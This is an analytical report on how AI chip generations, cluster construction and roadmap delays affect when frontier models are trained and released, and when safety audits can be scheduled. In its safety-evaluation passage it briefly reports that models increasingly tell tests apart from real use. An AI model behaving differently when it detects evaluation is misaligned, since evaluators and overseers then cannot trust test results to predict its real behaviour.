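# How hardware generation cycles shape the timing of frontier AI development and safety work

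## Chips, clusters and the steps in building a frontier model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI train their largest AI models on specialised chips, which they buy or rent by the tens of thousands. New generations of these chips now reach the market about once a year. A frontier model is one at or near the leading edge of capability when it is released, and training one usually takes a very large installation of fairly recent chips. The timing of new chip generations could therefore shape the timing of AI development, with training runs starting when new machines come online and models coming out some months later.

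People who work on AI safety have a practical interest in whether hardware determines when frontier models arrive. If it does, developers, auditors and governments can predict roughly when a stronger model is coming. They could then schedule alignment work, an audit or a regulatory check in a safety window, meaning a period they can foresee and use for such work. If algorithms, competition or product decisions determine the timing instead, chip launch dates are a poor guide and safety work needs some other trigger.

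### Accelerators and clusters

An accelerator is a chip for AI arithmetic, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), so named because the company first designed such chips to draw video games. Google has the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. The usual unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform close to 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second at 16-bit precision, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre.

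That is still far too slow to train a frontier model on one chip. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training. Erben and colleagues put it at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 3,000 years to do that much arithmetic. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would take a little over two months at the same 40%.

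A cluster is a set of accelerators connected by a network fast enough for all of them to share one training run. In each training step, every chip handles a slice of the data or of the model, the chips exchange results, and the software adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers). A slow network leaves expensive chips idle. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In July 2024, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100s. At that size, something breaks about every 30 minutes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculates that GPT-3's training run, which took two weeks in 2020, would take under two hours on Colossus.

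Nvidia has also moved from selling chips towards selling whole racks. Its annual report describes a Blackwell design that joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one liquid-cooled, rack-scale system (Nvidia, 2026). The links inside the rack are fast enough for a model to use the memory of all its GPUs as one pool. Buyers need a building that can power and cool these racks, so the chip and construction schedules depend on each other.

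### Chip generations

A chip generation is a family of accelerators that share one design. Nvidia's main data-centre generations are Volta (launched in 2017), Ampere (2020), Hopper (2022), Blackwell (2024) and Rubin (2026). The V100 is a Volta chip, the A100 an Ampere chip and the H100 a Hopper chip. The V100 had a top speed of 125 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a figure used in a worked example in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. The H100, two generations later, is about eight times as fast.

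Nvidia used to release new GPU designs roughly every two years, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA will now release new GPU architecture every year*. In June 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Taipei that the company now had a "one-year rhythm", as Caulfield reported on Nvidia's blog in *'Accelerate Everything,' NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX*. The yearly schedule includes upgrades as well as new designs. Blackwell and Rubin are still two years apart, with an improved version of Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra, in the year between. Nvidia's published roadmap continues this pattern with Rubin Ultra and then a generation named Feynman.

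Volume shipment, when Nvidia delivers a generation of chips in the tens of thousands, is a much better guide than the launch year to when anyone can train on them. Deliveries have sometimes run late. Rubin has now started to ship, and its systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter of sales, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

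*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that older chips remain useful for frontier work for roughly three to four years after a new generation launches. Developers therefore have a mixture of chip generations to train on at any time.

### How much computing a cluster delivers

One formula connects the chips to the size and length of a training run:

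training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × time

The third term, utilisation, accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data or for one another. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each delivers 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

At that pace a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to pass that mark was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. But Erben and colleagues give a utilisation range of 20% to 60% for language models, and the same run would take 58 days at 20% and 19 days at 60%. Someone outside the company who knows the exact number of chips could therefore still be wrong about the length of the run by a factor of three.

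A developer can predict when a training run will end much better than outsiders can. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). Once a company has settled on a model's size and data, it can calculate the total compute before the run begins and divide by its cluster's speed to work out when the run will end. For Llama 3.1 405B, this simple rule came within about 6% of a detailed calculation. Outsiders seldom know the number of parameters or tokens, since companies keep both secret.

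New chips raise only one term of the formula. A company can also buy more of the chips already on sale, which has contributed about as much as any other factor. Epoch AI attributed 40% to 48% of the growth in frontier training compute to larger numbers of chips, depending on how many top models the analysis covered. Longer training runs also add compute, but frontier runs usually last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues report a general belief that they are unlikely ever to exceed a year.

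The yearly release of new chips by itself gives a company little reason to delay a training run it could start today, though new chips matter because they make larger runs feasible. Nvidia claims that a Rubin GPU has about five times the training compute of a Blackwell one, TechSpot reported. Suppose a company could have the same number of Rubin chips in twelve months. A job that takes 15 months on Blackwell would take three on Rubin, so it would finish on the same day whether the company started now or waited. Only longer jobs would finish sooner by waiting. If the real gain is twofold, which may be closer to the truth for some work, the break-even job takes 24 months on Blackwell. Actual runs are much shorter than either.

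The formula also leaves out the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less arithmetic, and researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for such gains. A company can therefore increase its effective compute without installing more chips.

### From chip order to release

The timings in this table up to the end of pretraining come from Erben and colleagues, who stress that these figures are approximate and vary between companies. The later steps have no standard length.

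| Step | Timing | Need for new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering chips, building the site | 3–12 months before pretraining, often more | This step provides them |
| Design and small test runs | From 3 months to 2 weeks before | None |
| Committing the cluster to the run | Up to 2 weeks before | Chips installed and working |
| Pretraining | Typically 2–6 months | High, if the run is too big for older clusters |
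| Post-training | After pretraining | Depends on scale |
| Safety evaluation | During and after training | Low |
| Internal use | From the first usable version | Low |
| Release | When the company decides | Many chips to serve users, though not always new ones |

The 3 to 12 months listed for the first step looks short compared with what Nvidia reports. Its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual filing, gives manufacturing lead times of more than twelve months for some products and describes expanding energy supply as a multi-year process. Safety work can begin even at this early step, in the hardware itself. Petrie and Aarne propose a processor that checks what an accelerator is doing, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering, so that a developer could prove facts about a training run without revealing its methods. They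 guess that adding this to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Parts that fit existing accelerators could be ready sooner, though they might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

Next, engineers train small versions of the model to choose settings and forecast how the full model will perform. Older chips are good enough for these test runs. Erben and colleagues mention a check suited to this stage, in which the developer predicts how the full model will score on a set of tests and a regulator later compares the predictions with the results. Bad predictions show that the developer did not understand what it was about to build.

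The same study considers when a developer should notify a regulator that a model will cross a compute threshold, the amount of training compute at which a legal duty begins. Notifying at the planning stage leaves the most time to prepare, but the estimates are very uncertain then. The study favours notifying when the company commits its cluster to the run. By then the company knows its chip count, expected utilisation and planned completion date, and has not yet used most of the compute. However, this gives the regulator at most two weeks before training starts.

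Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, is the step that most needs a big cluster in one place. Developers save copies of the model during training and can test them for worrying abilities, although by then they have a strong financial reason to continue. Pausing also carries a safety risk, known as hardware overhang. If chips keep arriving during a pause, unused computing power builds up and allows a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends. Any safety window that works by holding training back faces this problem.

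Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable one, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Much of the training that shapes a model's behaviour, including its refusals of dangerous requests, happens at this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from size alone. This shift ties progress less closely to hardware, because a company can release several better models from one pretrained base. It also shortens development. Erben and colleagues point out that large-scale post-training skips the design of a new architecture and may need fewer test runs, and that development has no clear start date when a company updates its model continuously.

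Safety evaluation means testing for dangerous capabilities and trying to defeat the model's safeguards. It involves running the model, which can be done across smaller sites, so evaluators don't have to wait for the newest cluster. The time it takes depends mainly on staff, the tests and how long the company is willing to wait. More time does not guarantee better evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

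Before release, a company may use the model internally, for instance on its own code and research. Some risks begin at this point, so an audit conducted only at the public launch would come too late for them. After release, safety work continues through monitoring. A company can still restrict a model that it runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall one whose parameters it has published. Serving users also requires chips, and a company short of them might have to delay a model that is otherwise ready. Nvidia's annual report ranks inference, the running of finished models, ahead of training as the largest use of its systems.

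### Start dates, release dates and foresight

The case that hardware determines when training starts is strongest for pretraining, because a run that needs 100,000 linked chips cannot begin until the chips, the building and the power are in place. A run that began soon after a new cluster opened, and that the company could not have done on its existing hardware, would support this case.

Two companies with identical clusters could release models months apart, because post-training, evaluation, internal use and a commercial decision all come between the end of pretraining and the launch.

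When a cluster is ready might determine the week training starts, but outsiders could not predict that week if only the company knew it. They could easily predict the release dates of a company that brought out a model every spring, whatever chips it used. Auditors and regulators can plan only around dates they can foresee, and the public signs of when a training run will start are mostly chip roadmaps, sales figures and construction sites.

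## Chip roadmaps from Blackwell to Rubin: promised and delivered dates

Nvidia's roadmap gives the longest public notice of new hardware. In Taipei in June 2024, the company gave release years for its next generations: Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Rubin in 2026 and Rubin Ultra in 2027. In March 2025 it narrowed all three to the second half of their years and added Feynman for 2028. The years are still official, and *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) lists Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. Jensen Huang, who had announced the yearly schedule, resigned as chief executive in November 2026.

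| Generation | Announced | First promised | Volume shipment | First frontier model publicly tied to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | March 2024 | Late 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
| Blackwell Ultra | June 2024 | 2025 | August to October 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
| Rubin | June 2024 | 2026 | August to October 2026 | |
| Rubin Ultra | June 2024 | 2027 | | |
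| Feynman | March 2025 | 2028 | | |

The last column depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI credited Hopper chips and Blackwell racks for GPT-5.2, and Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra for GPT-5.5, but did not say how much of the work ran on each. Other models may have used the same chips earlier without any announcement.

Judged only by shipments, Nvidia's record is good, since all three generations due by now shipped in the promised year or within weeks of its end. But a year is a loose target, and chips still have to be installed in a working cluster after they ship. The delay between shipment and a working cluster was longest for Blackwell.

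### The Blackwell delays

In May 2024 Huang told investors that Blackwell shipments would start that quarter and increase in the next, and that customers would have data centres running by the fourth quarter. In August the technology news site The Information reported that a design flaw would delay the chips by at least three months. Nvidia then disclosed that it had changed the chip's mask, the template for printing its circuits, to raise the yield (the share of usable chips), and moved the increase in production to the quarter from November to January. In October Huang said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault.

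Nvidia's Blackwell chips were about three months late. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, traced the problem to packaging. A Blackwell GPU consists of two large pieces of silicon, called dies, joined by tiny bridges. The materials expand by different amounts as they heat up, so the assembly can warp and its connections can fail. After Nvidia fixed this, Blackwell sales rose quickly, to $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025.

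The new 72-GPU racks took longer. Press reports from November 2024 described overheating, and in January 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Nvidia's suppliers had overcome faults including leaking coolant, software bugs and bad connections between chips. Yet in August 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that nobody had completed a large training run on the racks. Huang's original schedule had data centres full of them running at least seven months earlier.

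The Information also reported in January that Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Phoenix, but OpenAI asked for Hopper chips instead when the delays appeared. This counts against the view that the arrival of new chips determines when training starts. A developer loses some speed and efficiency when a generation is late, but it can still start training if older chips are on sale.

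### Why a new rack takes months to become reliable

Even mature hardware fails often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. That is roughly one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, which is consistent with a failure every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

After each stop, engineers or their software must find the fault, swap in a spare and restart from the last saved copy of the model. If this takes ten minutes and a stop comes every 30 minutes, the cluster loses a third of its time. If new hardware fails three times as often, a stop comes every ten minutes and the run makes almost no progress. In practice, operators keep spares ready and try to restart only the affected part, but a modest rise in the failure rate can still make a long run impractical.

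A rack-scale system is harder to get working because its parts depend on one another. A Blackwell rack has more than 5,000 copper cables linking its GPUs, and liquid cooling that runs through every tray. A bad cable can disrupt work across all 72 GPUs in the rack, compared with at most eight in an ordinary eight-GPU server. Operators therefore run test jobs for weeks, replace the parts that fail early and update the software that controls the links. Some faults appear only when thousands of racks work together, so Nvidia can't find them all before delivery.

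A rack failure disrupts serving users less than it disrupts training, because the operator can send the users to another rack, while a training run may have to stop on every rack. A company can therefore profit from serving users on a new type of rack months before it would trust thousands of those racks with a pretraining run.

### "Full production" and the arrival of Rubin

On 16 March 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that seven chips of the Vera Rubin platform, which pairs the Vera CPU with the Rubin GPU, were "now in full production". In the same release, Nvidia said partners would offer products in the second half of the year. These statements can both be true because chips go into production well before suppliers finish racks. Developers could therefore expect to wait about half a year after the announcement before training on Rubin.

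Huang had already said in January, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, that Rubin was in full production. *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 25 August that a Rubin rack combined with Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator specialised for fast answers, had gone into full production. In Nvidia's quarterly results the next day, Huang described Vera Rubin as "now in full production", more than seven months after he first said so.

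The deliveries came that autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* gives Nvidia's forecast for the quarter, which matched the actual figure Shilov reported in November. Sales of that size show that Rubin had reached volume shipment. Even at a deliberately high assumed price of $10 million for each rack and its networking, $20 billion would buy 2,000 racks, or 144,000 GPUs.

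By then, racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to the results reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. The November list did not include Amazon's cloud service, which Nvidia had named in February among the first companies that would deploy Rubin. The list gave only examples, so Amazon may have had racks too.

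At an Nvidia conference in Washington on 1 December, vice president Ian Buck said that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. In *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, 박 (2026) converted this to 72,000 GPUs a month and added that Nvidia began deliveries only a month after producing its first production rack. According to Kerravala, the largest cloud companies put Rubin to work in about a month, half the time they had needed for Blackwell.

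There are good reasons to expect Rubin to go faster than Blackwell. It uses the same basic rack design, Oberon, which suppliers had already learned to build and cool. Nvidia also started testing a customer's software early. Roach (2026), in *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, saw a Rubin rack running OpenAI workloads in Nvidia's lab in July, before deliveries began. But "in production" at a cloud company may mean serving users rather than training models. Nobody has yet announced a frontier model trained on Rubin, and the experience with Blackwell is a reason to wait for one before calling the new racks ready for long training runs.

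The supply outlook has also weakened since the launch. In late November the bank Nomura lowered its estimate of 2026 deliveries of Rubin-family chips to 1.63 million and moved more deliveries into 2027, citing production constraints and a planned SpaceX buildout (EconoTimes, *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*, 2026). That many GPUs would fill more than 22,000 racks, far more than a few months at around 1,000 racks a month would provide. Nomura may be counting chips that have left the factory but are not yet in racks.

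### The dispute over the Kyber rack

Rubin Ultra was supposed to arrive with a new rack, Kyber, which would connect 144 GPUs, twice as many as the Oberon rack. Huang showed Kyber on stage in March 2026. On 6 July, SemiAnalysis posted that it had slipped by more than a year, to 2028. Other outlets repeated the report the same day, including The News International in *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026).

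The trouble was in the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack. Trays of GPUs plug into one side and trays of network switches into the other, and the board connects them without cables. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, by 龙, describes the board as hard to make because it has 78 layers, pressed together from three 26-layer boards, and copper lines at most 25 micrometres wide. Using cables instead would take more than 20,000 of them, make the rack over 30% heavier and badly weaken the signals.

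SemiAnalysis also reported trouble with two workarounds. Nvidia had designed a stopgap that placed two Oberon racks back to back, but cancelled it after cloud companies objected to the odd layout and the work of maintaining it. A larger system would join eight Oberon racks by optical links, but SemiAnalysis expected it to be late or to ship only in small numbers. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, wrote that this left Nvidia without a proven way to scale Rubin Ultra beyond the existing rack.

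Nvidia had also scaled down the chip itself. It had planned Rubin Ultra with four compute dies, but according to SemiAnalysis it kept only a two-die version with about half the performance. Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* attributes the change to packaging, the same stage of manufacture that delayed Blackwell. Together, the two changes cut the number of dies per rack by three quarters, from the 576 that a Kyber rack of 144 four-die GPUs would have held to 144 in an Oberon rack of 72 two-die GPUs.

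Nvidia denied the delay. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reported the company's position that its product roadmap was unchanged. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) found suppliers in Taiwan who also expected no change to the chip roadmap, whatever happened to the rack. A week after the first reports, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin and called the roadmap intact, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) noted that he did not address Kyber. In Nvidia's November results, Colette Kress, the finance chief and now interim chief executive, said "our roadmap is on track".

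These statements contradict SemiAnalysis less than they appear to, because Nvidia could ship Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks in 2027, call the roadmap intact, and still deliver Kyber in 2028. Kyber was never due before 2027, so the deliveries of late 2026 can't show whether it is delayed. The delay looks more likely than not, because SemiAnalysis is specific about the faulty part and the cancelled products, while Nvidia's public answers have been general. For forecasting AI progress, the smaller chip may matter more than the late rack, because Nvidia could meet its published date for Rubin Ultra with a much weaker system than it first described.

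### How rack memory limits the models that companies can serve

Kyber's size matters mainly because of memory. To answer a user, an accelerator must read the model's parameters from its memory for every token it produces. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. But different tokens need different parts, so the whole model must stay in memory.

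A model that exceeds one chip's memory must be split across several, which exchange data at every step. Each GPU in a Blackwell rack can send about 900 gigabytes per second to its neighbours, while a typical network link between racks carries about 50. Serving is therefore cheapest when the model fits inside one tightly linked group of chips, with memory left over for users' conversations.

| System | Accelerators | Shared memory (terabytes) |
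|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.6 |
| Blackwell rack | 72 | about 13 |
| Blackwell Ultra rack | 72 | about 20 |
| Rubin rack | 72 | about 20 |
| Amazon Trainium2 UltraServer | 64 | 6 |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | about 20 |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | about 1,770 |

A model with ten trillion parameters stored at one byte each would need 10 terabytes of memory, or 16 H100 servers. A Blackwell rack could hold it with about 3 terabytes left over, and a Blackwell Ultra rack with about 10. If each long conversation takes up 10 gigabytes, the Blackwell rack can handle about 300 conversations at once and the Blackwell Ultra rack about 1,000. The chips read the parameters once for the whole batch of users, so a larger batch requires less memory reading per user.

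Vladimir Nesov, an outside analyst who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argues that because of this limit, the size of the models companies offer widely grows in steps, as racks with more memory become common. Companies could afford to train much larger models, he reasons, than they can cheaply serve. The limit also affects training, because in reinforcement learning a model has to produce enormous numbers of trial answers on the same kind of hardware that serves users. On this view, a company might finish a large model and delay its wide release, or put off training it, until enough suitable racks are running.

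If Nesov is right, Rubin's extra speed makes a given model cheaper to serve but doesn't make room for a much larger one, because a Rubin rack has about as much memory as a Blackwell Ultra rack. The next big increase in memory would have come from Kyber with the original Rubin Ultra, at around 144 terabytes per rack. With half-size chips in Oberon racks, and memory cut in the same proportion, each rack would have about 36 terabytes. The reported changes to Kyber and Rubin Ultra would then delay very large models on Nvidia hardware, even though plenty of computing power was available to train them.

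The evidence for this is mixed. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that a Rubin rack produces tokens at about a tenth of the cost of a Blackwell one. A company that can barely afford to run its model would have a strong economic incentive to wait a few months for a saving even half that large.

But DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has shown that the memory of one server or rack is not a hard limit. In early 2025 it described how it served its 671-billion-parameter model V3 on ordinary eight-GPU servers. For the stage that writes the answer, it spread one copy of the model over 18 servers, or 144 GPUs, and arranged the work so that the chips calculated while data was moving. DeepSeek estimated that if it had charged full price for every token, its profit would have been more than five times its costs. Companies can also store each parameter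 in half a byte, train a smaller model to imitate the large one, or charge a high price and limit access.

Google's pods have far more linked memory than any Nvidia rack, though each chip connects directly only to its neighbours, so data between distant chips takes several hops. If memory were the main constraint, Google should have been able to offer much larger models than its rivals for years. Outsiders can't tell whether it has, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all keep their parameter counts secret. Memory probably affects a model's price and how many people get access more than whether it comes out at all. A delay in wide release would fit Nesov's theory, but a safety review or a chip shortage would explain it just as well.

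### DeepSeek's wait for chips

The best-documented link between chip supply and release dates comes from China. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its next model, R2, from May because it could not complete training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use them after the success of its R1 model in January. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not finish a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

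Hardware was only one cause. The same report said data preparation had taken longer than expected, and The Information had reported in June that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model's performance. DeepSeek had the Ascend chips, but they and their software were not good enough for the job, which is a different problem from late delivery.

DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out in April 2026, and its launch is the closest thing to direct support for Nesov's argument. DeepSeek told customers that a shortage of high-end computing power severely limited how much it could serve of the larger version, V4-Pro. It expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes (large groups of tightly linked chips) shipped in volume in the second half of the year. DeepSeek released the model as soon as it was finished, but wide, affordable access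 had to wait for new hardware. Export controls make this case unusual, since an American company in the same position could have rented more Nvidia chips.

### Google's and Amazon's calendars

Google designs its TPUs for its own use first, but also rents them out. It announced its sixth generation, Trillium, in May 2024 and opened it to all cloud customers that December. It announced the seventh, Ironwood, in April 2025 and made it generally available in November. In April 2026 Google split the eighth generation into two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, and promised both for later that year.

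These dates are a poor guide to when Google itself can start training. Google made Trillium generally available to outside customers in December 2024, and on the same day it launched Gemini 2.0, which it said it had trained on Trillium. The first frontier model publicly tied to Blackwell came about 11 months after volume shipments began. Applying that lag to Trillium's general availability date would have put the first Trillium model much too late.

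Amazon usually announces Trainium news at its annual conference at the start of December. It announced Trainium2 in November 2023 and opened it to customers in December 2024. In December 2024 it also announced Trainium3, promised it for late 2025, and released it on schedule on 2 December 2025. Anthropic is Trainium's main user and also advises on its design. Amazon's Project Rainier, a cluster with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, began operating in October 2025, almost a year after the chip became available.

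The leading developers therefore depend on different calendars:

- Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs.
- Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.
- OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral train mainly on Nvidia GPUs.

In its March announcement, Nvidia named Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI as developers looking to use Rubin to train larger models. In November it reported that Anthropic had gained access to more Blackwell and Rubin capacity through cloud providers. A company with three chip suppliers is harder to predict from any one supplier's roadmap, because it can use whichever chips are ready for its next training run.

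The industry's several schedules are not fully independent, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. 박 counts eight of these stacks in each Rubin GPU, or 576 in a rack, so making 1,000 racks a month takes 576,000 stacks. A serious shortage of memory or packaging could delay all three companies' chips at once. A fault in an Nvidia design, like Kyber's midplane, would delay only Nvidia's customers, and SemiAnalysis expects it to give AMD and Google a chance to move ahead in linking large numbers of chips.

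### How far off is a forecast from the roadmap?

The accuracy of the roadmap dates depends on what is being forecast. For volume shipment, the dates have been off by between zero and about three months. Blackwell shipped one quarter later than the schedule Huang gave in May 2024, and Blackwell Ultra and Rubin both shipped within the promised half-year.

Roadmap dates have been further off for hardware that can support a long training run. Blackwell racks were due in working data centres by the end of 2024, but deliveries picked up only in the spring of 2025. SemiAnalysis found that nobody had completed a large run by August, which puts the delay at roughly six months or more, though runs still in progress may account for part of that time. Blackwell Ultra went into racks that operators already understood, and a model tied to it appeared about six months after volume shipment. Training and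 testing would have taken a few months of that, so operators probably had usable clusters within about three months of volume shipment. The delay for Rubin is still unknown.

The largest delays have come with new designs. Blackwell introduced the two-die GPU and the 72-GPU rack, and both caused delays. Blackwell Ultra and Rubin kept the basic rack and arrived on time. Kyber is a new rack, and if SemiAnalysis is right, it will be more than 12 months late. Forecasters can allow for this by adding about three months to Nvidia's date when a generation reuses a proven rack, and six to twelve months when it needs a new one.

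The gap between the promised and actual dates for usable Nvidia hardware is typically about six months, longer than most frontier training runs, and the hardware has nearly always been late. These numbers are rough because they cover so few generations.

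## OpenAI from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6: training runs and the clusters behind them

OpenAI is a good test of how closely models follow hardware, because it trains mainly on Nvidia chips and its staff have publicly described how some of its models were developed. It spent about two years on GPT-4.5, which it started because it was expecting a large new cluster. By early 2026 it was releasing a new model about every seven weeks.

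### A project that began with a cluster

In April 2025 OpenAI published *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a recorded discussion between chief executive Sam Altman and three of the people who built the model. One of them, Alex Paino, said they had started about two years earlier because they knew a big new cluster was coming online. They aimed for a tenfold jump over GPT-4. OpenAI's convention is that a whole step in the GPT number represents a hundredfold increase in compute, so half a step is about tenfold.

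The team prepared for GPT-4.5 with several very large test runs, which engineers call de-risking runs. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the team had to check that each improvement persisted as the runs grew. According to Paino, OpenAI used much of this work to train GPT-4o, which needed far fewer people and came out nine months before GPT-4.5.

No single cluster available to OpenAI was big enough for the main run. Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, explained that the company had to train across several clusters and could not reuse the GPT-4 software unchanged. Connections between clusters are much slower than those inside one, and a fault in one cluster can hold up the others. The run began slowly, with some problems still unsolved. At one point the estimated finish was about two years away, but it moved closer as engineers fixed faults during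 training. They traced several seemingly unrelated faults to one bug in a basic routine for adding numbers. The bug crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps.

The cluster therefore determined roughly when OpenAI could start training, but how long training took depended heavily on software, and it could have taken a few months or two years on the same chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. The chip count comes from satellite images and an outside estimate. It covers only Goodyear, so the real number could be higher if some of the clusters Tootoonchian mentioned were elsewhere.

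Even so, the estimate is good enough to check whether OpenAI needed the new hardware. A middle value is about 63,000 H100s running for four months. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, each roughly a third as fast as an H100. Those chips would have needed more than two and a half years to do the same work, which makes GPT-4.5 one of the clearest cases of a training run that had to wait for new hardware.

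### The delay before launch

If Epoch AI's dates are right, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4.5 about five months before launching it on 27 February 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for its next big model and that the results had fallen short of researchers' hopes. OpenAI has not explained the wait, but extra work on a disappointing model is a more likely reason than a lack of chips.

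A chip shortage delayed wider access to GPT-4.5 by about a week. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", so only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan got the model at first. He promised that OpenAI would add tens of thousands of GPUs the next week, and that week it began to offer the model on its $20 plan.

GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 15 and 10 times the price of the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025.

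### Why GPT-5 needed a smaller run

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than six months after GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT had used far more training compute than the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published either model's training compute, so Epoch AI inferred this from cluster sizes, spending and changes in methods.

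Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Researchers then found ways to do much more reinforcement learning, which produced the first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and cost far less because post-training was a small part of the total.

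Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers:

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, as for GPT-4.5 | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Newer method, equal performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. The $200 million figure is only an illustration. In a footnote, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which cost around $500 million.

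This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. OpenAI could have gone further by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning on a bigger model is slower and more expensive because each trial answer takes more computing. Engineers must also experiment to find settings that work, and good training tasks take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

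The evidence that competition set the release date is circumstantial. It consists of the pressure on OpenAI and the choice the company made, with no insider account. Serving costs may also deserve more weight than Epoch AI gives them. OpenAI had just released a model it could barely afford to run, and it wanted to offer GPT-5 to everyone, including free users. Epoch AI replies that OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one. That is true, but OpenAI would have had to train the large one first. A shortage of chips for serving users could therefore have influenced GPT-5's size even if it did not determine the release date.

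A smaller final run did not mean that OpenAI needed fewer chips overall. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and training compute at about $5 billion in 2024, and projections for 2025 were about $9 billion. Using mid-range estimates of the number of chips, training days and price, the final GPT-4.5 run cost around $390 million, or 8% of the 2024 total. Most of the rest went on experiments, test runs and models that OpenAI never released. New chips can speed up this work without leading to a bigger final run.

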